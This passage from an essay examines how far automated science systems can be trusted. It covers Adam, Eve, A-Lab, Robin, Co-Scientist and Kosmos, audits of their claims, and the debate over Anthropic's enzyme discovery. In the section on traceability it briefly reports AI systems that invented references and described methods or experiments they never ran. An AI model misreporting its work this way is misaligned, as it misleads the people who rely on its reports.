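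It missed MEU1, whose P value was 0.14. This gene has a close relative, PNP1, which arose when a stretch of yeast DNA was copied long ago. If one gene can stand in for the other, deleting either has little effect. Backup heads caused the same problem in GPT-2 small. According to the team, duplicate genes are also the most likely reason biologists had not found many of these functions before.

Five out of six is a good score, but every gene in this control made the enzyme, so the control measures only how often Adam recognises a right answer. To measure how often it accepts a wrong one, the team would also have needed genes known not to make the enzyme.

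The gene BCY1 is the closest to such a case, and it is worrying. Adam concluded that BCY1 makes an enzyme called glutaminase. The P value was below 0.0001, and all 11 metabolites that should have affected the strain lacking the gene did affect it. By Adam's own standards, few of its conclusions had better support. But other experiments give good evidence that BCY1 makes part of a system that regulates other enzymes, and losing a regulator could explain the strain's odd growth even if the gene doesn't make glutaminase.

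The team lists BCY1 as a likely error, though the gene could conceivably do both jobs. It traces the mistake to the model, which includes no control mechanisms, so Adam could not represent or test the rival explanation. More repeats would not have helped. A smaller P value would have made people more confident that deleting the gene changes the yeast's response, which Adam got right, but it would not have shown why the response changes.

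### Three proteins in a test tube

Adam claimed that certain proteins carry out the 2A2OA reaction. Yeast growth is only indirect evidence of this, so the team made the proteins and tested whether they carried it out.

The researchers purified the protein from each of the three candidate genes and mixed it with the reaction's starting materials. If the protein was the enzyme, the mixture should produce glutamate. They also added a purchased enzyme that breaks down glutamate, producing a substance that absorbs ultraviolet light, so they could follow the reaction by measuring the rise in absorption. All three candidates passed this test, which the researchers also ran with no protein and with a protein from a gene that was not a candidate.

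This test-tube result is much stronger evidence than a fourth or fifth growth experiment would have been, because it could have failed for a different reason. A regulator like BCY1 might disturb the growth of yeast, but it would not produce glutamate in a test tube. However, enzymes of this family often work on several substances, so a protein may carry out a reaction in a tube that it rarely performs in the cell. The growth experiments help address this weakness by showing that the gene matters to living yeast near this point in its metabolism.

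The test directly checked only two of Adam's twelve new conclusions, and the other ten rest on growth measurements alone. It also covered a third gene, ARO8, but that gene already had the right label in a public database. For one of the two new conclusions, about the gene YER152C, the team says only that it "probably" makes the enzyme.

Three passes out of three is also a small sample. If only 37% of Adam's conclusions were true, three chosen at random would all pass about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 5% standard the result excludes only success rates below 37%. The team also did not choose at random, since all three conclusions concerned the same enzyme. Inspecting a sample is a sound idea, but people would have to inspect more of the output and choose cases in a way that could reveal mistakes like BCY1.

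Of Adam's candidates, ARO8 has the clearest support from later biochemistry. *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases* lists it among the enzymes that act on the relevant substance and assigns it a role in making lysine. It also lists a related gene, ARO9, which was not among Adam's candidates. *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates* counts two enzymes for this step in yeast but still calls the fungal enzyme "poorly known". In 2009 King's team wrote that Adam's result sheds light on a 50-year-old puzzle and perhaps solves it, and later work supports the first claim better than the second.

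### Eve and the toothpaste ingredient

Adam's successor, Eve, looks for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs against neglected tropical diseases* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve tests compounds on genetically altered yeast. Yeast, people and malaria parasites all need an enzyme called DHFR to grow. The researchers replaced yeast's own DHFR gene with the parasite's version in one strain and the human version in another. Each strain glows in its own colour, so Eve can measure them separately while they grow together in one well. A promising compound slows the strain with the parasite's enzyme but not the strain with the human enzyme, whereas a compound that simply poisons yeast would slow both.

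Eve works in three modes. It first screens a collection of compounds one by one, then retests the promising ones at several doses. In the third mode, it forms hypotheses by fitting a formula that predicts a compound's activity from the short chains of atoms in its structure, and uses this to choose what to test next. It prefers compounds with high predicted activity, but also ones whose activity is hard to predict, since testing these improves the formula more.

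In one trial, Eve started from results on 4,800 compounds, then chose and tested three rounds of 96 compounds. Simulations with a library of 14,400 compounds suggested that the cheapest policy was to test between a third and a half of the library and then stop. According to Williams and colleagues, the only intellectual work people did was to build the yeast strains and define the prediction problem. People also had to start some of the programs by hand.

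Eve's best-known finding concerns triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in some toothpastes. Researchers had known since 2001 that triclosan stops malaria parasites from growing in the laboratory, and assumed it did so by blocking an enzyme called ENR. But later work showed that the parasite does not need ENR while it lives in human blood, so triclosan had to be stopping its growth there in some other way.

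Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018) report in *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action of triclosan* that Eve screened about 1,600 approved drugs. Eve found that triclosan slows the growth of yeast that depends on a malaria parasite's DHFR, including versions that resist an existing drug. It then repeated the test at six concentrations, with eight copies of each, and got the same result.

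People then purified DHFR from one parasite, *Plasmodium vivax*, and from humans, and measured how much triclosan it takes to halve each enzyme's activity. It took 0.775 micromolar for the parasite's enzyme and 17.2 for the human one, about 22 times as much. Next, they gave living parasites of another species, *Plasmodium falciparum*, the gene for human DHFR. If triclosan harms parasites by blocking their DHFR, the less sensitive human enzyme should protect them, and it did. (Activation patching relies on the same kind of swap.) They also simulated how triclosan fits into each enzyme, and the results agreed with the measurements.

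The enzyme test did not cover DHFR from *P. falciparum*, which causes about 90% of malaria deaths, because the researchers could not purify a stable form of the enzyme. In living parasites, the human enzyme gave only partial protection, probably because many of them made too little of it. Still, four kinds of evidence point to DHFR, and they share few weaknesses. Triclosan is not yet a malaria drug, and results in mice conflict. Some later drug-design papers, such as *Structure-Based Design and Pharmacophore-Based Virtual Screening of Combinatorial Library of Triclosan Analogues*, still target ENR.

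Eve identified triclosan as a malaria lead through plain screening and repeated tests. It didn't use its learning mode because Williams and colleagues thought the collection of approved drugs was too small. The discovery is therefore evidence that a robot can pick out a lead that merits several months of work by people, but not that Eve forms good hypotheses, though news of a robot scientist discovering a malaria treatment could give that impression.

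### A robot checks the cancer literature

Eve has also been used to check people's findings. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used software to read 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extract about 35,900 statements that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity. They selected 74 that involved important genes and either cancer treatments or dietary supplements. Two teams, working months apart in the same laboratory, then used Eve to treat two standard types of breast cancer cell with the drugs and measure the gene's activity. Eve did not choose any of the hypotheses, which came from the literature.

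For 43 of the 74 statements, at least one team found a significant change in at least one type of cell. Some of these changes went in the opposite direction from the one reported in the paper, so not all 43 claims were confirmed. For example, one paper reported that resveratrol, a plant compound, raises the activity of PTEN, a gene that suppresses tumours, but Eve found that resveratrol lowers it in both types of cell.

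Eve confirmed 22 statements in the right direction. Six held in the same cell type as in the original paper. Four were reported in one of the two cell types and held in the other, and twelve were reported in different cells altogether.

Even the 22 probably include a few flukes. With two teams and two types of cell, a statement could have up to four chances to pass. At a threshold of 5%, a statement with no real effect behind it would pass at least once in four tries about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), so about 14 of 74 such statements would pass by chance. Requiring the effect to be in the predicted direction cuts this to about seven. The robot's results are therefore much better than chance, but a single pass is weak evidence for any one statement.

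A failure to reproduce a result is also weak evidence that the result is false. Roper and colleagues give several reasons why Eve might not reproduce a true result, such as small differences in procedure or cells that have changed over the years in different laboratories.

People also had to check the software that read the papers. They compared the 43 statements with the original papers and found four that the papers did not make and one where the software had the direction of the effect wrong. In two cases the software had misread a paper as saying that the drug silibinin lowers the activity of a gene, but when Eve tested this, the claim was true.

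The main argument for having machines run the experiments is cost. Roper and colleagues estimate that Eve could test the remaining statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. A project that repeated cancer experiments by hand spent $52,574 per paper, although it did much more work on each one. Robots can also do the replication that few scientists want to spend their careers on.

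### Was the answer already in the set-up?

King's team raised the objection to its own work that Adam's discoveries may already have been implicit in what people gave it, since people wrote the model, chose the database and fixed the form of every hypothesis. This is a version of Lady Lovelace's objection, made in the 1840s, that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could not originate anything and could only "do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

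The team accepted that Adam's knowledge was modest but denied that it was trivial. That seems right, because an answer can be implicit in a set-up without anyone knowing it. Every theorem is implicit in its axioms, yet no one proved the local smoothing conjecture until 2026. In Adam's case the answer wasn't even implicit in the computer. The database and the model suggested three genes for 2A2OA, but only experiments on yeast could show whether they mattered.

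The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams made a broader attack in a letter to *Science* in June 2009. They thought the team was "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise". They distinguished normal science, which works within accepted ideas, from revolutionary science, which replaces them. In their opinion, machines might automate normal science, but normal science adds little to knowledge, and there is no mechanism by which a machine could do revolutionary science.

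Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), including King, gave the team's reply in *Make way for robot scientists*. They said that the letter dismisses the vast bulk of science as unimportant, and that critics who cannot imagine a mechanism have not shown that none exists. They proposed the mechanism that had worked in chess, where skill ranges continuously from beginner to champion and computers climbed slowly through the whole range. They expected the same in science, from Adam through the average scientist to Darwin and Newton.

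The chess comparison looked optimistic in 2009 and looks much more plausible now that machines prove famous conjectures. But chess has fixed rules and a clear measure of success, and so does proving a conjecture that somebody else has stated. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) makes a version of this objection that still applies despite such proofs. It argues that great scientists are mostly "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems", so the hard part is formulating the problem. By this argument, Adam did the easy part, and so would a much more powerful machine if people gave it the problems to solve.

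Originality matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a machine's results than it did to Anderson and Abrahams, because an unoriginal result can still be true. But the fixed set-up can cause errors, because a machine confined to one set of answers will tend to pick the best one in the set even when the truth lies outside it. This probably happened with BCY1. People found the likely error by reading the literature, which was not confined to Adam's model.

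### A-Lab, which judged its own products

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley that makes new materials as powders. Its targets were compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Software proposed up to five recipes for each, based on recipes for similar materials in the literature. Robots then mixed the ingredients, heated them and ground up the product. If a recipe failed, the software worked out which reactions had gone wrong and planned another.

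A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to tell whether a recipe had failed. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, which gives each material a pattern of peaks. Two machine-learning models estimated from this pattern what the powder contained. Another program then checked the estimate by adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fitted the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab counted the recipe as a success. The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so it compared the products with patterns it had simulated from calculations.

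The original paper reported that A-Lab made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. Without the original data files, they had to trace the X-ray patterns from the published graphs. They found errors in 35 of the 36 samples that the original paper classed as full successes. The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly in 18 cases, and in 24 there was no evidence that the atoms had the predicted order.

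The second error concerns the many targets that were ordered versions of known materials. In the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regular positions. Chemists have long known a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in which the two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The ordered form should give an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the sample has none there.

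There is also a neat check on the size of the crystal's repeating unit. This is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a random mixture it should lie in between, in proportion to the ingredients. With a quarter of the metal atoms being nickel, that gives

4.214 − 0.25 × (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 4.204

A-Lab's own file for the sample gives 4.203. So the powder looks like the familiar mixture. (A-Lab had not made this one alone, since people had reground and reheated the sample by hand.)

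Five of the targets contained lead and antimony. In three of these, X-rays could hardly have distinguished the ordered form from the random one, because the atoms whose order was in question scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues point out that all five are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

The critics' main complaint about method is that A-Lab looked only for evidence that its target was present, without checking whether known materials could explain the pattern equally well. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, had already responded to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but he maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

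The paper's 2026 *Author Correction* reports a reanalysis of the X-ray patterns by hand. It excludes one compound that had been in the software's training data, which leaves 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 and was inconclusive for the other four, so the success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%. The correction also explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". Reviewers checked the reanalysis.

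Leeman and colleagues found errors in 35 of 36 successes, while the other group confirmed 36 of 40 from much the same patterns. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. The corrected paper counts one if the powder contains the target in an ordered or a partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues think the disordered form is usually a different material that was already known. The critics have largely won on novelty, which the authors no longer claim. The two groups still disagree about whether the software read the patterns correctly, because the corrected paper says that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included.

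People did check A-Lab's conclusions, but both published checks reused the X-ray patterns that the software had used. King's team checked Adam's conclusions with a different kind of experiment, purifying the proteins instead of returning to the growth curves. The closest equivalent for a powder would be to measure which elements it contains, as many chemical societies require for any new material. In a mixture, however, this gives only an average over everything present, so it works well only on a nearly pure sample, and A-Lab moved on to the next target as soon as more than half of a powder was the target material.

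## Machines propose and people test, as in AI-driven biology

A-Lab ran its own experiments and decided which ones had worked. Biologists who use language models usually do both themselves. They use the models to read papers, suggest hypotheses and analyse data in quantities no person could manage, and then test the hypotheses in the lab.

The best argument for this arrangement is that ideas have become easy to produce, while experiments are still hard to run. If most of a machine's suggestions are useless, biologists waste some time at the bench, but they don't end up believing anything false, because a useless drug usually fails in lab tests however persuasive the case for it. They can also reject a suggestion before anyone acts on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, a review article, contrasts this with agents that carry out their own plans, where one unsuitable choice can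 spoil several later stages.

The arrangement also needs *traceability*, which means every claim links to its evidence, such as a paper or the code that produced a number. A person who doubts one claim can then check it without redoing the whole project. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) divides traceability into two requirements: every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence, and the chain must support the claim.

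Many systems fail the first requirement. Meng and Pfister's team at Google audited 75 papers that AI systems wrote about computing problems. The worst system invented 21% of its references. Some papers described sophisticated algorithms when the code contained a simple rule of thumb, much as Tan's interpretability agents described experiments they never ran. Google's own system invented no references, because it looks each one up in a database instead of recalling it. The second requirement is harder to automate, since somebody has to read the evidence and judge whether it supports the claim.

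### Who did what in Robin and Co-Scientist

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that work roughly like this: Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, and Co-Scientist, from Google.

Robin looks for drugs that might treat a given disease. In *Robin*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of one disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model then compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned a layer of cells behind the retina that swallow debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more, read about 400 papers on the subject, and ranked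 30 candidates in the same way.

The researchers treated retinal cells with each of the top five candidates, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, found that a compound called Y-27632 helped. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells and suggested more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan, which blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

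Co-Scientist is more general. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain that it starts from a research goal in plain language. Several agents then propose hypotheses, criticise them, hold a tournament between them and revise the winners. In one test the goal was to find existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. People and machines divided the work as follows:

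| Step | Robin, macular degeneration | Co-Scientist, leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People named the disease | People set the goal and supplied a list of 2,300 approved drugs |
| Proposing ideas | Robin | Co-Scientist |
| Ranking ideas | A language model, following instructions based on experts' choices | Co-Scientist's tournament |
| Choosing what to test | People, guided by Robin's ranking | Oncologists, who picked five of the top 30 |
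| Running experiments | People | People |
| Analysing the data | Finch, with prompts from people | People |
| Confirming the analysis | A scientist, using the same data | People, with three repeats |

In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say that people did the physical experiments "but the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". That somewhat overstates the AI's role, because experts influenced even the ranking of ideas. The team asked them to compare pairs of Robin's ideas and had another model turn their choices into instructions for the judge. (The judge then agreed with the experts on about seven of the top ten ideas and was more consistent than they were, giving the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.) Finch also relied heavily on prompts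 that specialists had refined.

The claims had become more modest by the time the paper appeared in *Nature*. The 2025 version reported "a novel treatment" and a system that could fully automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". The published version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), reports "promising therapeutic candidates" and claims full automation only for generating hypotheses and analysing data.

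In Finch's analysis, ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold (a 650% increase). When a scientist repeated the analysis on the same data, the increase was 1.75-fold (75%). Both results indicate that the drug works in the dish, but they differ greatly on the size of the effect. The only difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is a correction for background light, which they say was minimal, so it doesn't seem to explain the gap. Finch's answers also vary from run to run, and Robin can reduce this random variation by launching ten analyses and looking for a consensus. But all ten runs can make the same mistake, and only a separate analysis would reveal it.

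Critics on Twitter called the ripasudil idea "obvious in retrospect". The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Andrew White of FutureHouse took this well, since it meant that people believed the idea. The critics have a point, because Robin had processed a paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal cells engulf material. But Ghareeb and colleagues found no earlier proposal to use ripasudil for this disease. Its long use in people's eyes makes it a convenient candidate, though it still has to be shown to work in patients with the disease.

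Three of the five drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated patients, and Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease. In a harder test, the system had to find drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory, and it had no help from experts in doing so. Experts then chose three of its suggestions for testing, and one, a compound called KIRA6, worked.

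Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against control cells without leukaemia. Halving growth took 10 nanomolar in the leukaemia line and 180 in the control cells. But the team tested four leukaemia lines, and two of the others needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. For those two lines, a dose that stopped the cancer would have harmed the control cells first. This is a good argument for testing ideas by experiment, which can show where an idea fails as well as that it works.

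The rankings are much weaker evidence than the experiments. Co-Scientist's hypotheses get higher scores the longer it runs, but its own agents do the scoring. Experts also ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research problems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was too small for reliable conclusions.

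### How new was the gene-transfer hypothesis?

Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel in protein shells, which need tails to get the DNA into a new cell. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent years working out how the same cf-PICIs reach very different species. They found that the shells pick up tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and that the tail determines which species the DNA can enter. Google's team asked Co-Scientist the same question, and within two days it had ranked this explanation first.

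The Imperial team chose this question because they had already explored it and knew the answer, as José Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. That made the test a positive control, and nobody had to wait ten years for the result. Co-Scientist could not look the answer up because, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the team had held back its findings over a pending patent.

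The dispute is about how much the system had to work out. Gottweis and colleagues write that the system had "only minimal background information". Horizons reports that it received the research question, the introduction and the reference list from the Imperial study. It also had a 2023 paper by the Imperial group about how these elements steal tails from phages. The researchers then believed that an element could take a tail only from a phage in the same cell. They had since discovered, but not published, that an element can also use tails floating outside the cell. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already in print, though scattered.

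Both descriptions can be true, since the conclusion was new to the published literature but Co-Scientist needed only a small step to reach it. It may even have had an advantage over the people, who wrongly believed in a restriction. Maria Liakata, a language-processing specialist at Queen Mary University in London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI can create new knowledge by combining existing information, but she regarded Google's study as "more of a showcase paper".

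The people may have supplied the hardest part of the research, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delegate it. Asking how these elements reach so many species, and providing a paper about stolen tails, already narrows the possible hypotheses a great deal. The Imperial team could measure how much the 2023 paper helped by repeating the test without it. They could also add questions for which the literature suggests an attractive wrong answer, since one success cannot show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

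### Kosmos and its 102 statements

There is a better estimate of the error rate for Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific. Several of Robin's developers also worked on it. A scientist gives Kosmos a goal and a dataset, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis. Scientists who collaborated on the project estimated that a full run did about six months of their own work.

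Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts had to run their own analysis or search the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This is a strict test, because someone who reads the code alongside the claim can easily repeat its mistake. But it measures only whether the statements are accurate, so a statement could pass even if the paper it cites is irrelevant.

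| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

(Mitchener and colleagues give the percentages. Only one set of whole numbers fits them.)

So each report contained seven false statements on average, and nothing in the report shows which ones they are. Synthesis statements, which combine data with literature to interpret a result, were the least accurate. The sample included only nineteen of them, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%, but even 77% is lower than the rates for the other two kinds of statement.

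Some of the drop is to be expected. If a synthesis depends on one analysis and one statement from the literature, both have to be right. Assuming that the errors are independent, that happens with a probability of

0.855 × 0.821 ≈ 0.70

The experts accepted only 58%, so Kosmos probably made further mistakes in putting the pieces together.

One of its successes shows how this can happen. Researchers had found that cooling protects the brains of mice from injury, and they gave Kosmos measurements of small molecules in the cooled brains. Kosmos reproduced the team's unpublished analysis almost exactly. It found that the building blocks of nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) had decreased while finished nucleotides had increased, and concluded that the cells were recycling old material. It then went further than the team by ruling out the alternative, that the cells were making nucleotides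 from scratch. But the data gave only the amount of each molecule at one moment, and choosing between the two explanations requires knowing how fast each process was running. The numbers and the papers about recycling were correct, but they did not justify ruling out the alternative, and Mitchener and colleagues say that this last conclusion cannot be considered definitive.

In a field that mainly produces measurements, people could take the machine's analyses and do the interpretation themselves. That division doesn't work in interpretability, because the field's product is interpretation, which is the machine's least reliable kind of statement. An agent can measure attention weights and patching effects correctly and still wrongly conclude that a head "copies names", which is a claim about what the measurements mean.

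Traceability also helps least with synthesis. A false synthesis statement can link to correct code and a real paper, and a reader who checks both will find nothing wrong with either, because the mistake is in how the statement connects them. Reviewers with little time should therefore start with the synthesis statements, which made up 19% of the statements in the Kosmos sample but 8 of the 21 errors (38%).

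### Ten thousand random gene sets

Experts are expensive, and a fluent explanation can mislead them too. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) used null models to test three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about radiation and cancer.

The first hypothesis concerned p53, a protein that switches on many other genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-damage genes before radiation predicts how strongly a cell's p53 system responds afterwards. This sounds reasonable, since cells need to detect damage before p53 can respond to it. The data covered four kinds of human cell.

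Nusrat and Nusrat scored each kind of cell on the average activity of the five genes and on its p53 response, based on nine genes that p53 controls. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.40, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical), so cells with more active damage genes responded slightly less, if anything.

It's hard to know from that number alone whether −0.40 means anything. So they replaced the five genes with five others picked at random, calculated the correlation again, and repeated this 10,000 times. No one has a theory about why a random set of genes should predict the p53 response, so the random sets serve as the null model. The P value is a simple proportion:

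P = (random sets with a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction) / 10,000 = 0.756

About three quarters of the random sets did as well as the five genes that Kosmos had chosen for good biological reasons, so the data did not support the hypothesis.

One can confirm this by counting the 24 ways to rank four kinds of cell. Of these, 18, or 75%, give a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. Two give a perfect correlation, so even a perfect result would happen by chance about 8% of the time. This dataset therefore could not have supported the hypothesis by the usual 5% standard. A reader could have followed every citation in Kosmos's report without noticing this.

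Kosmos's second hypothesis, that two genes predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation, did better. The auditors compared each gene with 10,000 random single genes in 16 kinds of cell. OGT had a correlation of 0.23, which 34% of the random genes matched. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 39 of them matched.

Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery. That claim is probably too strong, because Kosmos had analysed the same 16 kinds of cell before it suggested the gene. If it picked CDO1 because of how the gene behaved in those data, CDO1 was bound to look unusual when the auditors reanalysed them. Anyone who searches 10,000 genes for a high correlation can expect to find dozens with one as high. The P value of 0.0039 is valid only for a gene chosen without looking at the data. The auditors acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets. A test on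 new cells would settle the question.

The third hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. In 248 patients, the disease came back at 2.46 times the rate for each extra point on this score, and a standard test gave a P value of 0.007, which many researchers would have accepted without further checks. But 37% of random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. The auditors' explanation is that the activity of many genes reflects how fast a tumour is growing, so almost any dozen of them may help predict the outcome.

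Kosmos's genes beat 98% of the random sets on a different measure, how well the score sorts patients by the time until their cancer returned. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore called the result ambiguous. The comparison of effect sizes may also have understated how well Kosmos's genes did, because an effect "per point" depends on how widely a score varies between patients, and scores from random sets can vary much less.

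A null model built from random gene sets can be too easy to beat, because the expression levels of genes that work together tend to rise and fall together, while those of random genes mostly don't. The auditors suggest using random sets that share more of the real genes' properties. Even a crude null model was enough to reject the p53 hypothesis, and it needed only a short program and public data.

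### Who guided Claude to the enzymes?

Experiments and null models can show whether a hypothesis is right, but not where it came from. Anyone deciding how much research to delegate to AI also needs to know the hypothesis's origin, because a machine that finds things after an expert tells it where to look is much less useful than one that finds them by itself.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents based on its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system has repeated stretches of DNA like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but Anthropic did not know what the enzymes do. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026) reports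 in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers had prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. People do all the work in Anthropic's laboratory, according to a passage from the announcement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre objected that a University of Copenhagen team had been studying the same system for four years. Mestre said the team had often used Claude in this work and given it important findings, and suspected that the discovery drew on them (Anadolu Ajansı, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, 2026). Mestre also said the new finding matched the team's work, and doubted that the AI had made the discovery independently (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery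 on its own?*, 2026).

Anthropic's account is plausible, because the enzymes are in the DNA for anyone to find and scientists often make the same discovery independently. If two groups noticed the same pattern, that is some evidence that the pattern is real. But Mestre's doubt about the AI's independence is also reasonable, because "high-level direction" could mean many things. A scientist might have asked the agents to look for unfamiliar enzymes, or for a particular family of enzymes next to repeated DNA in viruses. The published result would look the same either way, but the second request would give away much of the discovery.

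Traceability of the kind that Kosmos provides would not settle this. It links each claim to the evidence for it, and both sides could accept every link while disagreeing about who thought of looking there. Outsiders would need a record of the search itself, as complete as the one Adam kept of its experiments. It should include:

- every instruction that people gave the agents, with the time, including any they gave during the search
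- every earlier run, including those that found nothing, since people may have learned from them where to look
- the other candidates that the agents found, and who decided that this one was worth pursuing
- the papers and databases that the agents consulted

The first three would show how much people guided the search. To test the suspicion about the Copenhagen conversations, someone would also have to search Claude's training data for them and inspect the logs of who had access. Anthropic could hardly publish users' conversations, but it could let an independent auditor do both checks.

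An outside group could then give the same instructions to the same version of Claude several times and count how often it finds the enzymes. The group would have to block the agents' access to anything published since September. It couldn't use a model trained after the announcement, because its training data might include the answer.

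## People keep the questions and the understanding, as many mathematicians ask

Anthropic's agents found a new enzyme system without finding out what the enzymes do. Machine proofs often similarly leave mathematicians certain that a theorem is true but with little idea why. On the fourth view, such a result can be correct and still fail to serve the purpose of research, so people should keep choosing the questions and should understand the answers, whatever work they delegate in between.

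People have a practical reason to keep the understanding, beyond the pleasure of mathematics. Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. People who lack a crucial piece of understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they will probably ask for the wrong thing, and even a perfectly reliable machine will then give them a correct answer that doesn't help them.

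Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, has a small example of what a proof can offer besides the truth of its theorem. Both 5 (2² + 1²) and 13 (3² + 2²) are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 (7² + 4²). This always happens. One proof simply multiplies out the brackets:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this line, but it leaves the result mysterious. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The *norm* of such a number is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Since the norm of a product is the product of the norms, the theorem follows.

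The second proof also gives people an idea of what to try next. Replacing i with √−2 changes the norm to a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form should also have that form, and it does. For example, 3 (1² + 2×1²) times 11 (3² + 2×1²) is 33 (5² + 2×2²). Someone who knew only that the original theorem was true might just as reasonably have tried sums of three squares, but the product of two of those isn't always a sum of three squares. For example, 3 (1² + 1² + 1²) and 5 (2² + 1² + 0²) are sums of three squares, but 15 is not.

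### Tymoczko and the proof nobody could read

Philosophers began arguing about this soon after Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko gave three criteria for a proof. It convinces mathematicians. It is *surveyable*, meaning that a person can read and check all of it. And it is *formalisable*, meaning that someone could write it out as steps in a formal logic. Mathematicians normally find a proof convincing because they, or colleagues they trust, have surveyed it.

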